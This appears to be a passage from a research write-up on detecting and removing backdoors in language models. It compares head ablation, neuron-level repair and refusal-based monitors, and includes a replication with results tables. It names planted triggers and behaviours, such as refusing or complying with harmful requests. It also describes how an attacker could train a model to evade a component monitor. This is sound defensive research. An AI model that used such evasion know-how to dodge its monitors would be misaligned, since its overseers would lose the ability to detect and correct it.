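A monitor for refusal would flag a harmful request when the components that normally produce a refusal stay inactive. It would also flag ordinary jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply without a planted trigger, but most defenders would want to know about those too.

The difficulty is deciding whether the request is harmful. In the earlier study of critical neurons, harmful requests with a trigger looked more like harmless requests in a late layer. If the monitor judged the request from that layer, it would predict a helpful answer and find no mismatch when the model prepared to give one. The monitor should therefore judge the request using a separate model or the token positions before the trigger, which later tokens cannot influence. The second option fails if the trigger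 opens the prompt.

Hughes and colleagues measured the size of the refusal direction in clean and backdoored versions of six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the backdoored versions it was either almost the same as in the clean ones or slightly smaller in the middle layers, and the researchers judged the gap unusable for detection. But they compared whole models and did not test whether the refusal signal disappears on a particular triggered prompt, which is what the monitor would check for.

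### What it costs to disable a shared component

If a few components carry a backdoor, disabling them seems a natural defense. An early method of this kind was fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced for image classifiers in 2018. It removes neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs, on the assumption that some of them serve only the backdoor, and then trains the remaining network further on clean data. Liu and colleagues included the further training because an attacker could defeat pruning alone by making the backdoor use the same neurons as clean inputs.

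Component overlap creates the same problem in a language model. Lasnier and colleagues warn that naive ablation could damage general capabilities, and their results for natural German support this. Kulumba and colleagues stopped the French trigger by corrupting the last position, but did not measure how much of its normal French ability the model lost.

Ablating the components a trigger affects could have the same effect as the trigger itself. Suppose a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests by suppressing the attention heads that normally produce refusals. Any search for components the trigger affects would rank these heads highly, but disabling them would remove the model's refusals whether or not the trigger is present.

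Disabling the component that best detects a trigger may not stop the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, one attention feature in layer 15 perfectly separated French-triggered prompts from the controls, but removing it did not reduce the language switch. Removing a selected set of residual-stream features in the same layer cut the share of triggered prompts continued in French from 82 to 3 per cent, and a similar intervention cut German from 92 per cent to zero. These figures measure only the language of the reply, so a model that produced gibberish could score as well as one that returned to sensible English.

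### Counting refusals that the usual measure misses

Measuring only attack success can make a repair look much better than it is. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that ablating about 3 per cent of a model's attention heads reduces the attack success rate by over 90 per cent. The method takes each head's average output on triggered prompts, inserts it into runs on clean prompts, and ranks the heads by how much this promotes the planted behaviour. A later version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats the claim.

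In 2026 an independent researcher repeated part of this study and published the results on an online forum. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer any request with "I am sorry. I can not help with that" when the prompt began with "Current year: 2024". The researcher then set the highest-ranked heads to zero and tested each model on 256 triggered prompts it had not seen in training. The table gives the attack success rate, which counts only replies that contained the exact sentence.

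| Heads ablated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99.2% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 84.4% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 74.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 98.1% | 65.2% |

Thirty-two heads are 3 to 4 per cent of the total in these models. The reductions are far smaller than 90 per cent, but they broadly agree with the original results for this backdoor, where ablating 32 heads left success rates of 90.6 per cent for Qwen and 69.5 per cent for Llama. The claim of a 90 per cent reduction may hold for the other backdoors that Yu and colleagues studied.

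The researcher then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the replies into good answers, strange answers, wrong answers and refusals. Its labels matched the researcher's own on 91 per cent of a sample of 280. On this measure, the improvement on Llama disappeared. With 32 heads ablated, Llama still refused about 99 per cent of triggered prompts, but many refusals began "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry".

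On Qwen, ablation restored some good answers, but no number of heads did so without also damaging normal behaviour. Answers to prompts without the trigger began to get worse when the researcher ablated two heads, while the attack still succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time. The success rate did not fall noticeably until four heads were ablated. As the number rose, the model also started to refuse harmless requests that contained no trigger.

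The researcher also tested Yu and colleagues' gentler intervention, which subtracts a vector, the sum of the top heads' average outputs on triggered prompts, from the activations at one layer. To measure its effect on usefulness, the researcher defined a behavioural attack success rate:

B = 1 − (share of good answers after repair) / (share of good answers expected without the trigger)

For Llama, 30.5 per cent of the answers were good after the repair, compared with an expected 65.6 per cent, so B was 54 per cent and the repair had reduced the attack by 46 per cent. Judged by the count of exact refusals, the reduction appeared to be 95 per cent. For Qwen, the corresponding reductions were 28 and 75 per cent. The measure also affected which layer looked best. On Llama, it was layer 20 by the exact count, but the repair produced about ten times as many good answers at layer 11.

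These results come from one kind of backdoor in two models with about seven billion parameters. Setting a head's output to zero is crude, and replacing it with a typical value might do less harm. The fine-tuning that planted the backdoor had already made Qwen's ordinary answers worse, and ablating a single head improved them a little. The researcher did not establish what the ablated heads normally do. The damage is consistent with component overlap, but it could also come from disturbing later layers that rely on those heads for something unrelated to the planted behaviour.

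### Repairs that preserve normal ability

*SafeSeek*, which has the same first author as *Backdoor Attribution*, reports much better results. Its method searches for two sets of components at once, a small one that reproduces the backdoor and a large one that answers normally with or without the trigger. For backdoors, it works with individual neurons, including those inside the attention sublayers. The search used 100 examples, and the repair removed between 0.08 and 0.42 per cent of the models' neurons.

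The table shows results on prompts from data sets that the researchers did not use to plant the backdoors. Each cell gives the value before and after removal. ROUGE measures the overlap in wording between the reply to a triggered prompt and a reference answer. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Model and planted behaviour | Attack success | ROUGE | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusing | 100% / 0.4% | 3.5 / 45.5 | 72.5 / 72.0 | 68.8 / 67.2 |
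| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful compliance | 96.1% / 5.5% | 14.4 / 91.1 | 72.6 / 70.9 | 69.4 / 67.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, wrong label | 100% / 30.1% | 14.7 / 70.3 | 73.8 / 73.3 | 69.7 / 66.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, refusing | 99.6% / 5.5% | 7.2 / 44.9 | 80.3 / 86.3 | 75.5 / 75.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, harmful compliance | 89.5% / 6.3% | 13.8 / 89.6 | 86.1 / 82.8 | 76.1 / 74.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, wrong label | 100% / 6.6% | 9.8 / 91.0 | 88.9 / 86.5 | 77.2 / 76.3 |

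The rise in ROUGE makes it unlikely that the models replaced one refusal with another. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, the repaired model scored 45.5 on triggered prompts, while the original model without a backdoor had scored 44.9. The repair worked least well on the Llama backdoor that produced wrong labels when triggered by a poetic style, where nearly a third of the attacks still succeeded.

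A failed variant of the method shows why researchers should report a model's ability alongside attack success. Without a technique that keeps the switches strictly on or off during training, the attack success rate fell to zero, the best result in the study. But the score on GSM8K also fell to zero, and the score on MMLU fell to 25.9 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

The successful repairs suggest that these backdoors did not depend much on neurons the model needs for other tasks. *SafeSeek* describes the backdoor components as independent of normal abilities, but its search penalizes overlap between the backdoor components and those that support normal abilities, so the method itself produces part of the separation. The researchers planted these backdoors by brief fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. Such training may create a more self-contained backdoor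 than the one in Gaperon, which a model acquired while learning French.

Ablating whole heads did less harm here than in the replication. When limited to heads, the search removed 3.6 per cent of those in Llama 3.1 8B. Attack success fell from 100 to 14.4 per cent, and the model scored 72.9 on GSM8K and 68.1 on MMLU. This search optimized the set of heads as a whole and rewarded normal behaviour, whereas the replication ranked heads individually by their role in the backdoor. The tests also differed, and the mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions used here might not reveal that a model had started to refuse everyday requests.

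Other methods retrain the components or cut connections between them. *SafeSeek* also describes fine-tuning only the backdoor components, about 1 per cent of the parameters. This brought attack success close to zero, and the model then scored about 69 per cent on MMLU and about 68 per cent on GSM8K. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) work with a small intrusion-detection network of about 10,500 weights. They find paths through the network that triggered inputs use much more often than clean ones, then delete the weights where those paths begin. They acknowledge that this may remove some weights that legitimate inputs need.

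All of these repairs require inputs that contain the original backdoor's trigger. The merging method in *Backdoor Collapse* does not require such inputs, because the defender can use the triggers of the added backdoors to find what to repair. In one example, the layers most important for the original backdoor moved from around layer 18 to around layer 4, where the added backdoors were.

### Component monitoring and OOD detection together

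A component monitor and an OOD detector require different knowledge and have different blind spots.

| | Component monitor | OOD detector on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender must know | The behaviour to guard, its components, and when users legitimately ask for it | A trusted set that covers normal use, and which layers to read |
| What it misses | Behaviours that nobody named, and triggers that use other components | Triggers whose activations look typical or differ only slightly |
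| Main source of false alarms | Legitimate requests that the monitor misreads | Harmless but unfamiliar inputs |

If a monitor watches only a few components, an attacker also has only those few to avoid. The two larger Gaperon models could predict French about as well without the heads that the trigger shares with natural French, so other components can produce the same behaviour. An attacker who controls training could add a penalty for using the watched heads on triggered inputs, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues did for high Mahalanobis scores. An attacker who can only poison the data has less control over which heads the model uses.

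Investigating every alarm from both the component monitor and an OOD detector would give the widest coverage. In the earlier bell-curve example, an OOD detector with an AUROC of 0.95 raised about 1,000 false alarms per million inputs at its stricter threshold and caught an average of 2.2 of 10 triggered inputs. That many false alarms for so few catches is hard to justify for a behaviour the component monitor already covers, but the detector's alarms might also reveal a backdoor that nobody had thought to guard against. Investigating only the inputs that both flag would remove most of the false alarms, but would catch at most 2.2 of 10 triggered inputs on average.

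A component monitor could also select inputs for a slower test. Functional attribution takes 12 seconds per prompt, so testing only the 160 prompts flagged in the last row of the false-alarm table would take about 32 minutes of processor time, instead of months for the full million. Functional attribution might still fail on triggers that share heads with normal behaviour, so a person would also have to examine the flagged prompts.

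If that examination uncovered a fixed trigger, the defender could insert it into clean prompts to produce as many triggered inputs as *SafeSeek* and similar repairs require.
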